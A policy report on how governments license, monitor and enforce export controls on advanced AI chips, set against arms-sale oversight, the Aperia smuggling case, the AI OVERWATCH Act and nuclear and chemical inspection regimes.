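The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules are national measures because the usual international route, the Wassenaar Arrangement, no longer works well. Founded in 1996 with a small secretariat in Vienna, it is a group of 42 governments that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia, but not China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Members put the lists into their own law and decide for themselves which exports to approve.

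Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement has to agree before an item is added to its control lists. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has had good reason to block controls on advanced technology, much of which it can no longer buy openly. Other members have therefore worked out controls among themselves and adopted them separately. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. A year later the European Commission added similar items to the EU list. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but the rules start on different dates and may differ in detail, so a buyer can look for a country that has not yet adopted them.

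The common list is also poorly suited to AI. Its long-standing control on fast computers counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which many scientific and weapons simulations need but AI training mostly does not. By this measure, NVIDIA's B300 is less sensitive than the older H100 because it is much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, even though it is much faster at AI work.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors because its members have made no commitments to each other that an inspector could check. It is not a treaty, and members don't have to prove to each other where their exports ended up. They exchange information on sales they have refused, so that a rejected buyer can't just buy from another member. Inspectors would need access to private companies, many in countries outside the arrangement, and Russia, as a member, would have to agree to their appointment.

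### Singapore

Singapore is not a Wassenaar member but bases its controls on the lists of Wassenaar and similar groups. Singapore Customs issues the permits, including for some listed goods that only pass through the port. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said that Singapore would enforce multilaterally agreed controls (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025). He repeated to parliament that it does not enforce other countries' own rules (MHA, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). So if a Russian objection keeps an item off the Wassenaar list, Singapore doesn't control that item either unless it adds it itself.

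Singapore helps the United States in other ways. It prosecutes people who lie there about where goods are going, and it can arrange visits by US officers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government knows "exactly" how data centres in Singapore deploy their advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

Singapore's government can account for only a small share of the chips billed there. NVIDIA attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but Singapore uses only 1% of the chips, because most of those billed there go straight to other countries. If both figures are shares of NVIDIA's global sales, the government can account for about one in 22 of the chips billed to Singapore.

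### Malaysia's permit

Many AI chips go to data centres in Malaysia. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit. The legal text of the same date, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), instead requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people involved in such weapons. It also covers chips from any country, not only the United States.

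The difference could decide a prosecution, because someone who sent H100s from Johor to an internet company in Shenzhen could argue that no notice was due, since nobody suspected a link to nuclear or chemical weapons. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (Rahmat Lim, 2025), a law firm publication, also interprets the directive this narrowly but says it is unclear whether the ministry would.

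The ministry's instructions to companies suggest that it reads the duty broadly. The procedure in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* has three steps:

1. The exporter compares the chip with the technical thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered, and the H100's is more than three times that.
2. If the chip meets the thresholds, or the exporter can't tell, the exporter sends in a form at least 30 days before shipment. It asks for the end user, the end use, the quantity and the route.
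3. The ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat replies by email whether a permit is necessary.

The procedure also applies in Malaysia's free zones. Under the directive, a permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. For American chips, Malaysia therefore asks to see the American licence, though it does not enforce American export law. A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million), and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. A large smuggler could treat the fine as a business cost, but probably could not treat a prison term that way.

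The controls above concern chips leaving Malaysia. Malaysia requires no permit to import them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. According to the same report, the ministry has visited data centres where Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate is a tenant, and described the visits as routine monitoring that did not clear the company.

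The visiting officials seem to have had nothing to compare the servers with. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has also said that data centres have to disclose their chip imports, but if so, he should not need that list. Perhaps the disclosure duty is new, or many companies ignore it. The customs service sees import declarations, but these may describe a server without naming the chips inside.

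Malaysia's government knows even less about who uses the country's data centres, because its rules do not require them to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. NVIDIA, by contrast, requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and keep Chinese business to 49% of their services. Because that cap is a percentage, a large data centre could comply with it and still far exceed the American limit of 12 million TPP.

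Malaysia's government is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips illegally. Johari said the investigation would examine shipping manifests and customs declarations, and that he had not yet seen documents showing that data centre tenants had traded the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Manifests are a reasonable place to start, but smugglers are unlikely to list the chips accurately. Officials would learn more by comparing import records with the chips installed in data centres.

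Malaysia has also promised to tell data centre operators not to host or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported in November. This would extend the Entity List's effect inside Malaysia beyond what American law alone could guarantee.

### The United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues permits for dual-use goods, while federal and local customs services check cargo. For AI chips, agreements with the United States probably matter more than this office. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to G42, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 is an AI company with close ties to the Abu Dhabi government.

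A deal of this kind gives the United States information it lacks in Malaysia, because before the chips arrive the buyer has to agree to report. It works best with a few large customers, since Washington could not negotiate separately with each of the 117 data centre projects Malaysia has approved.

### The European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom

EU Regulation 2021/821 sets a common list of dual-use goods and common rules for exporting them, but the Commission does not issue licences. An exporter normally applies in the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid for exports from anywhere in the EU. Most listed goods can move between member states without a licence. A company therefore can't switch to a more lenient authority just by moving its servers to another member state, although it might do so by opening a subsidiary there.

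EU member states can add their own export controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking equipment. Other member states can then require a licence to export the same goods from their territory. The EU AI Office, which oversees large training runs, has no role in these controls.

In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) licenses exports. It handles routine cases itself and takes politically sensitive ones to the economics ministry and the Foreign Office. Customs officers check exports, the Customs Criminal Office investigates, and public prosecutors bring charges. A company that applies to export listed goods must name a member of its management who is personally responsible for export control. In both the Taiwanese and the American Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse company insiders of evading controls on AI servers. The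 German rule seems useful here because a personally liable manager has a reason to find out what the sales department is doing.

The UK's Export Control Joint Unit combines officials from the Department for Business and Trade, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The business secretary formally grants the licence. The Foreign Office advises mainly on the destination and the Ministry of Defence on military risks, while others give technical advice on subjects such as encryption. If the advisers disagree, the case goes to ministers rather than through a series of committees like the American one.

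The unit's compliance officers audit exporters' records in Britain. HM Revenue and Customs investigates violations, Border Force checks cargo at ports and airports, and the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute. Like the Netherlands, Britain has added national controls on semiconductor and quantum technology, in force since April 2024. None of these bodies has a network of officers abroad comparable to BIS's small one.

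### China controls chips coming in

China's Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of dual-use goods, including rare earths and other materials that chip and electronics makers need. It consults other ministries, and the customs service checks shipments. But China imports the most advanced AI chips, so its export licences have little effect on who gets them.

Other Chinese bodies restrict purchases of foreign chips. The Cyberspace Administration, which also runs the filing system for chatbots, reportedly told large internet companies in 2025 to stop buying one of the chips NVIDIA made for China. Customs officers can then hold the goods at the border, and even H200s that BIS had licensed needed Chinese import licences. There seems to be no public timetable for these decisions, whereas applicants to BIS know the deadlines.

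China's Ministry of Commerce also schedules US officers' visits to check American chips there, so it influences whether the United States can verify its own exports.

### From Taiwan through Singapore to Johor

Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds 100 servers containing a total of 800 H100s. Together the chips have a TPP of about 12.7 million, just above the American limit for remote access by Chinese companies. A Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent buys the servers and says it will run them in its own data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The servers go by air to Singapore and then by lorry across the border.

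| Stage | Local authority | Local requirement | US licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Taiwan | International Trade Administration, customs | A permit if Taiwan's list covers the servers; true export papers | To send them to Singapore |
| Passing through Singapore | Singapore Customs, police | A permit if Singapore's list covers them; true declarations | To re-export them to Malaysia |
| Arriving in Johor | Malaysian customs | Import declaration, no permit | No new one if the user is the one licensed |
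| Passing to another company in Malaysia | None identified for AI chips | None identified | For an in-country transfer |
| Renting to Chinese companies | None identified | No duty to disclose users | If they can use more than 12 million TPP |
| Leaving Malaysia | MITI, customs | Notice and, if MITI requires it, a permit | For another re-export |

The United States claims jurisdiction because the EAR apply to the chips wherever they go. But the servers never enter the United States, and customs officers in Taiwan and Singapore have no general duty to ask for an American licence. The Malaysian ministry asks for one only if the servers leave Malaysia. A seller that intends to comply with American law will apply to BIS before shipment, and BIS can then check the buyer's claims. If the seller or buyer lies, BIS may not learn of the shipment.

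Several stages have no mandatory check. Before the sale, no official has to visit the buyer's premises. In Singapore, customs officers may open the crates but don't have to. When the lorries reach Johor, no Malaysian official has to confirm to Singapore or Taiwan that 100 working servers have arrived at the declared address. After installation, no official has to count the servers or ask who is using them. BIS can request a visit, but it doesn't have to make one unless a licence condition requires it.

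The servers can also fly directly from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur, with the Singaporean company only paying the bill. Singapore Customs then never sees them. The buyer, bank account and contract are in Singapore, but the goods and the evidence of what happened to them are elsewhere.

Shanmugam described this problem in March 2025 when he announced a case involving much the same route. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said in MHA's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). By then he had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. In November 2026 Singapore's authorities said they had received only limited help from the Americans with the inquiry they began in 2025. The next day Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed. Singapore may have asked informally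 or about other companies, but either way the three governments had not combined their records after more than 20 months.

### The Aperia prosecution

The case Shanmugam announced is still in court. It began with an anonymous tip-off, not an inspection or a customs check. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, three of whom were charged with fraud the next day, according to Must Share News' *2 Singaporeans charged in raid over Nvidia chips fraud linked to China*.

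Prosecutors say three executives of the Aperia group, a cloud business, conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reported that they allegedly told these suppliers an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The servers went to Malaysia, and the authorities have not publicly established whether they went on to China.

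In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies and added charges that included money laundering. Police also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. The newest defendant, Shi Bingjie, faces 41 charges of acquiring proceeds of crime. Two companies linked to him bought 917 servers from Aperia International for more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the total was close to $100 million, each server cost about $109,000. That is low for a server with eight H100s and fits the authorities' caution that some servers may not have held NVIDIA chips.

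Five people and six companies now face charges. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison, while prosecutors in Taiwan are seeking at most five.

None of the reported charges is for breaking an export control. In 2025 Shanmugam suggested that the defendants might have deceived Singapore's own agencies in customs documents, but the fraud charges that followed concern what they told the suppliers. The suppliers had asked who would use the servers, as American rules encourage them to do. A false answer can be a crime in Singapore, even though breaking the American rule is not. If a seller never asks, Singapore's prosecutors may have no false statement on which to base a fraud charge.

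## How the division differs for weapons and other dual-use goods

In the Aperia case, one private company told other companies who the servers' users would be. When the United States sells a missile, the buyer is normally a government, which promises Washington directly that it will not pass the missile on without permission and will let American officers inspect it. The State and Defense departments run this system, and Congress is notified of large sales in advance. Some members of Congress want to extend this advance notice to AI chips.

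### State, Defense and Congress

A foreign customer can buy American weapons from the manufacturer or from the US government. When the manufacturer sells directly, it applies to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for a licence, and the Directorate can refer the application to the Defense Department. Makers and exporters of weapons must also register with State every year, and each licence covers one end user. For dual-use goods, BIS requires no registration and can put several end users on one licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

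In a government sale, State decides whether to allow the deal and Defense carries it out, so Defense sells some arms exports and reviews others. The two governments sign a "letter of offer and acceptance", which sets out the goods and the conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total for this system at $117.9 billion in fiscal 2024, including $96.9 billion that allies and partners paid with their own money.

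The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the government to notify Congress before either kind of sale if it exceeds a set value. For many years the threshold was $14 million for major equipment going to most countries, and higher for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress usually has 30 days to respond, or 15 for those allies. To block a sale, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto. It has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

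Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* explains that State starts consulting the relevant committees while the executive branch is still considering a sale. By custom, an objection from a senior committee member can delay the notice for months. State also publishes its notifications of commercial licences. One of its lists, *Notifications to the Congress of Proposed Commercial Export Licenses* (2025), covers 38 letters. For chips, the public learned how many BIS had approved for China only because a committee chairman used a special power to release the figures.

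### Blue Lantern

The US State Department checks commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Embassy staff make most of the visits, which can take place before the department grants a licence, before shipment or after delivery.

In fiscal 2025 the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them unfavourable, compared with over a third in fiscal 2024. BIS made over 1,400 checks on dual-use goods in fiscal 2024, nearly five times as many as State began on commercially sold weapons that year.

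The 27% is weak evidence of how many weapons are diverted, because State selects deals for checks that already look doubtful. It screens applications against a watch list of about 295,000 names, and in fiscal 2025 it reviewed 173,514 possible matches. For firearms, GAO found that State and Commerce generally select less than 2% of applications for a check.

The most common problem was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. State also recorded 29 cases of unreliable parties or damaging information, 20 in which it could not confirm that someone had ordered or received the goods, nine in which it could not confirm that a company existed, and five of insecure storage. These add up to 118, more than the roughly 95 unfavourable cases (27% of about 350), so some cases must have had more than one problem. After an unfavourable check, State can refuse the licence, remove the company from it or start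 an investigation. Like BIS, it can penalise a buyer for refusing a check but cannot force the buyer to allow one.

### Golden Sentry

Defense monitors weapons from government sales through a separate programme, Golden Sentry, which the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages. DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* lists four duties that every buyer accepts:

- to use the weapons only for their intended purpose
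- to get written consent before transferring them
- to protect them about as well as the United States would
- to let US representatives observe how it uses them.

Defense staff at US embassies do the checks. For ordinary equipment, they have to make only one check per country each quarter, and they get no money for it. What they see during other duties can count as a check. Officials in Greece told GAO that they may complete a check after seeing American equipment in a military parade.

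For sensitive items, such as some missiles and night-vision devices, the staff visit every year, inspect the storage site and compare serial numbers with their records. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), one officer said he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. Officers arrive with a list of serial numbers, and the host government has already agreed to the visit. Both would help BIS inspect AI chips at a data centre in Johor.

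The system works poorly in wartime. *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports, from an inspector general's audit, that Defense had current records for 44% of the sensitive items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69% before the Gaza war. The auditors blamed staff shortages as well as the fighting. The Dayton Daily News describes the 44% as a share of the items available for inspection, so the share of all such items may have been lower. In Ukraine, the DoD Inspector General found that American and Ukrainian staff could make only limited serial-number inventories. Since 2022, Defense has allowed governments in war zones to count their own weapons and report the results.

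State is responsible for investigating the possible violations that Defense tracks, but it does not always do so. By February 2025 Defense was tracking 158 possible violations. Of the 53 cases still open, State had known about 23 for more than three years. State has told Congress of only three violations since 2019. In one case an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. Defense's records included the missile's serial number, but the State official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated.

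GAO examined 12 incidents, each involving a different country. While State was supposedly investigating them, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those 12 countries. A Defense official said that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the host country. Even perfect records would not solve this problem. The reported freeze on Entity List additions had a similar motive.

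Another weakness of Golden Sentry, which GAO identified in 2022, is that Defense had not designed its checks to detect whether a country used the weapons for an unauthorised purpose. An officer can confirm that a missile is still in its container, but finding a helicopter in the right hangar doesn't show whether it has flown a forbidden mission.

### Nuclear exports

The United States divides nuclear exports among three agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator, licenses reactors, nuclear fuel and equipment specially made for them. The Energy Department authorises technology and assistance, such as an American engineer's help with a foreign reactor design, but needs the State Department's agreement. BIS licenses dual-use goods that could help a nuclear programme.

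Congress reviews nuclear exports at an earlier stage than weapons exports. A country generally cannot receive American reactors or fuel until it has signed a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The country promises to use them peacefully, accept international inspections, and get US consent before transferring or reprocessing the material. Congress reviews the agreement and can block it by joint resolution, but it does not then review each shipment of fuel.

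A single agreement between governments might suit AI chips better than a review of every sale. The US government could negotiate inspection visits, inventories and customer records once with Malaysia, for example, instead of company by company. The G42 deal in the United Arab Emirates came close to such an agreement, but Congress had no formal vote on it.

### A missile, a machine tool and an AI server

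A five-axis milling machine is a typical dual-use item. It moves a cutting tool and a piece of metal in five directions at once, and can make parts for a car, a jet engine or a centrifuge that enriches uranium. BIS licenses exports of the most precise ones. The table compares one of these machines with a sensitive missile sold by a government and a server holding eight H100s.

| | Missile | Machine tool | AI server |
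|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | State approves, Defense runs the sale | BIS | BIS |
| Congress | Notified above a set value; can block by law | No review of single sales | No review of single sales |
| Buyer's duties | Government promises on use, transfer, security and access | Licence conditions, if any | Licence conditions, if any |
| Checks after delivery | Yearly inspection | Occasional BIS visit | Occasional BIS visit; NVIDIA's software for some |
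| Tracing each unit | Serial number in US records | Serial number; the maker often installs and services it | Serial number and secret key, but no central list |
| Remote use | Little need for control | Little need for control | Licence for Chinese access above 12 million TPP |

The differences in the rows on Congress and the buyer's duties come from the law. Congress could require the buyer of an AI server to accept the same four duties as the buyer of a missile. A company's promise would be weaker than a government's, because a company can dissolve itself and its own government may not let US officers in. But BIS would at least have a promise to enforce.

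The law also treats services differently. State licenses "defense services", such as training a foreign army to use American equipment, and Energy authorises nuclear assistance. BIS has no such clear power over services, so lawyers question parts of its remote-access rule. If the law classed chips as weapons, the agency that took over from BIS could much more easily argue that it could control help given to a foreign user. Congress could give BIS that power directly, as the Remote Access Security Act would have done.

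AI chips are easier to locate than missiles, but it is harder to tell how they have been used. A powered-on chip can respond to a location check over the internet, while someone has to visit a crated missile to confirm where it is. That visit also confirms that the missile has not been fired, but finding a server in its declared rack does not show who has used it to train models.

Machine tools have had a simple form of location control for years. Some makers, including DMG Mori, fit their machines with a device that locks the machine if it is moved, and the owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it. This suits machines that weigh several tonnes and rarely move. Data centre staff often move and replace servers, so a lock triggered by movement would keep disabling servers during routine work.

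The gap in inspections comes partly from resources. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, while Defense can use staff already posted to embassies. If all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 had arrived, and officers read one serial number a minute for eight hours a day, a full count would take about 1,830 working days. That would occupy eight of the 11 officers for a year in one country, not counting travel or the time to open the servers. Random samples would take far less time, so BIS could check the largest sites yearly if China agreed.

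According to DSCA's manual, the law also requires a yearly report to Congress on the costs and staff numbers of Defense's programme. BIS has fallen behind with its own annual reports.

### Commerce as promoter and regulator

Critics of the present arrangement point out that the Commerce Department exists to help American companies sell. Its International Trade Administration finds foreign customers for them, and BIS, under the same secretary, may then have to deny licenses for sales to those customers.

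GAO found this conflict in the monitoring of firearms. BIS has no dedicated officers for some regions where guns are often diverted, so it may ask the trade staff to make the check. The same employee could introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to decide whether that distributor is honest. GAO also found that the two offices had no guidance on separating these duties. BIS can face the same problem with chips wherever it lacks its own officer.

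The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An independent regulator of this kind could license chip exports, although it would struggle to make the foreign policy judgements that a sale to China involves.

State and Defense would not solve the problem of promotion, because they promote arms sales. According to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*, President Trump issued an order in February 2026 calling for a review of the enhanced monitoring rules and a catalogue of weapons that the government wants allies to buy.

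Defenders of Commerce say that it knows the technology and the market, and that the other departments can object to its licences. Its knowledge matters because chips change quickly and most customers are ordinary companies. A reviewer unfamiliar with a distributor cannot tell whether its order is unusually large. But BIS has lost experienced staff, which weakens the argument from expertise. The other departments do have the right to object, but that did not get Megaspeed listed quickly.

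Two earlier transfers between the departments suggest what moving chips might do. Licensing of commercial satellites moved from Commerce to State in 1999, after American companies had given China technical help following failed rocket launches. European competitors then advertised satellites without American parts, which customers could buy and launch without State's permission. American manufacturers complained of lost sales, and in 2013 Congress cleared the way for most satellites to return to Commerce. Foreign buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives to NVIDIA today than satellite buyers had then, but a long period of State licensing could encourage them to find some.

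In March 2020, export licensing for most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns moved the other way, from State to Commerce. GAO compared the three fiscal years before the change with the three after it, adjusting for inflation. Total exports rose by 7%, but exports to countries with a high risk of diversion or misuse rose by 60%, from $63 million to $101 million. Exports to resellers rose by 20%.

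In October 2023 Commerce paused new gun export licences for private buyers in many countries, partly because someone had used a legally exported gun in a political assassination in a neighbouring country. The following year it introduced a presumption of denial for such buyers in 36 countries and shortened licences from four years to one. The Trump administration withdrew most of these restrictions in 2025.

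The increase does not prove that Commerce was too lenient, since demand may have grown for other reasons. The change also added review by Defense, which had declined to look at these firearms applications when State handled them. GAO found fault with State, whose bureaus reviewed Commerce's firearms applications inconsistently and sometimes duplicated each other's work.

On balance, the case for moving chip licensing to the State Department is weak. The move would involve Congress and bring firmer promises from buyers, but Congress can require both by law without moving the licensing officers. The case for taking BIS out of the Commerce Department is stronger, particularly while the government collects 25% on H200 sales to China and so has a financial interest in them.

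### Obama's single licensing agency

The Obama administration wanted to end the split. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single control list, licensing agency, enforcement coordination body and computer system. He thought the government spent too much effort on minor parts and too little on the technology that mattered most. He also described a British transport plane that sat disabled in Australia for hours because the Australians needed American permission to repair it.

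The administration made the changes that did not need Congress. It moved many less sensitive military items, such as ordinary aircraft parts, from State's list to Commerce's, set up a centre to coordinate enforcement, and brought more of the departments onto a shared computer system. The firearms transfer of 2020 continued this work.

Creating the single agency required a new law, because State and Commerce get their powers from separate statutes. Congress never passed that law, and its committees had little reason to want it. In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee oversees arms exports and the Banking Committee oversees dual-use exports, so a merger would probably have reduced the influence of at least one of them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 then gave Commerce's system a permanent legal basis and made a merger less likely.

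A single agency might have settled the Megaspeed case sooner, since no department could have waited for another to act. But if the agency's head had wanted to delay the listing, other departments might have had even less power to object, depending largely on whether they kept a right of appeal.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a smaller change in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he introduced in December 2025 while the administration was moving to approve H200 sales to China. The bill would leave licensing with Commerce but give Congress 30 days to object before BIS could approve sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It would cover chips at least as capable as NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip made for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits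 Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

Under the original bill, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the procedure has three steps:

1. BIS sends two committees the application, including the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions.
2. BIS certifies that enforceable safeguards keep the buyer from supporting the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. It also certifies that the sale will not reduce American supply or the US lead in installed computing power.
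3. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days, BIS may not issue the licence.

The certification would matter more than the vote. A President who wants to sell chips to China will veto a resolution against the sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. But BIS would still have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support those capabilities, even indirectly. It would also have to explain how the licence deals with any Chinese law that obliges companies to help the security services. An honest official would struggle to sign this for Alibaba or Tencent, which are both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties.

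The workload would be manageable because BIS had approved 21 applications for China by May 2026, fewer than the 38 arms licences in State's list. The review would add 30 days, so an uncontested application would take about 69 days instead of 39. Unlike the arms rules, the original bill has no minimum value, so Congress would be notified of an order for one server as well as one for 75,000 chips.

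The original bill would also cancel existing licences for these countries and block new ones until 14 days after Commerce and other departments sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the departments could prolong the ban indefinitely by delaying it. American companies that passed a security review could send chips to most other countries without a licence if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States.

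The proposal would not require BIS to notify Congress if a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese parent got a licence to rent chips to ByteDance, because the chips would go to a Malaysian company. A Chinese customer could therefore get the same computing power without the review.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports the bill as an extension of the oversight Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. Opponents say it takes too much power from the President. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that a Democratic House could approve chip sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She is wrong about approval, because the bill lets Congress block a licence but not grant one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that accused the bill of limiting the President's authority.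 The bill does limit that authority, as intended. Mast dismissed the criticism as NVIDIA's "lobbying talking points".

A more serious objection is that Congress could stop an order for American chips a month after everyone else had agreed, so a Chinese company planning a data centre may prefer domestic chips. Losing the sale would not bother supporters of a ban, but it would bother those who want China to remain dependent on American chips.

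The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By July, it was one of three chip bills in the Senate's package of defence amendments, with a ban on sales of chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwells shortened from two years to 18 months, according to Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The defence bill that the full House passed had no comparable provisions.

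Senator Tim Scott reportedly gave his approval to all three chip bills on 3 December, so in early December AI OVERWATCH was likely to become law in some form. It was less clear how much of the arms-sale procedure would survive, because Kasanmascheff mentions only a ban in the Senate's proposal and describes Congress's review as part of the House bill. Negotiators can also remove a provision at the last moment. In 2025 the Senate passed another chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, but it was left out of that year's defence bill after the White House opposed it.

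## Inspecting training runs under an international agreement

No treaty obliges a government to let foreign inspectors watch a training run. Governments have accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases, and anyone designing a similar system for AI would probably start from one of those inspection regimes.

### Nuclear, chemical and missile inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each of these countries declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. The agency's inspectors count fuel rods, weigh and sample material, and install seals and cameras. They make about 3,000 visits a year. A country can reject a particular inspector but cannot refuse inspection altogether.

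The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg. If the material could go straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month. An AI agreement would need similar figures for how many missing chips matter and how soon inspectors must notice.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected chemical factories since 1997. Its staff normally leave after seven years at most, and a similar limit would make it harder for an AI inspection body to build up expertise in hardware. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another, declared or not. The executive council can stop one only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The host country can keep inspectors outside the site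 for up to 108 hours after they land, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a country whose accusation proved unfounded would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return.

The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors, not an international agency, to verify the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The American inspectors worked for a new Defense Department agency, which also escorted Soviet inspectors around American bases. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Up to 30 Americans also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left its gates, while Soviet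 inspectors did the same in Utah.

| | IAEA | OPCW | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employs inspectors | The agency | The organisation | Each of the two governments |
| Grants access | Host government, under its safeguards agreement | Host government, under the treaty | Host government, under the treaty |
| Develops equipment | The agency, with much research by member states | Commercial suppliers and member states; members approve the list | Each government, with the other's agreement |
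| Judges violations | Board of 35 countries, which can go to the UN Security Council | Executive council and conference of members | Each government, after talks in a joint commission |

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, the treaty's joint commission could not settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An international judge might not have done much better, because either country could veto any Security Council action to enforce a ruling. China has the same veto, so a US–China agreement on AI would probably also leave each government to judge whether the other was complying.

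### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile working on a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at undeclared sites. The inspectors checked what Iraq had declared and had no routine right to enter the centre's other buildings.

After the war the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, they found lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed the lorries. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which countries declare more and admit inspectors to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material.

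Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces for particles left by uranium enrichment, which can last for years. Inspectors of AI training runs could not rely on similar evidence, because a developer can move the trained model elsewhere, erase the disks and show them a room of ordinary servers. They would have to arrive during the run or have a reliable record of it.

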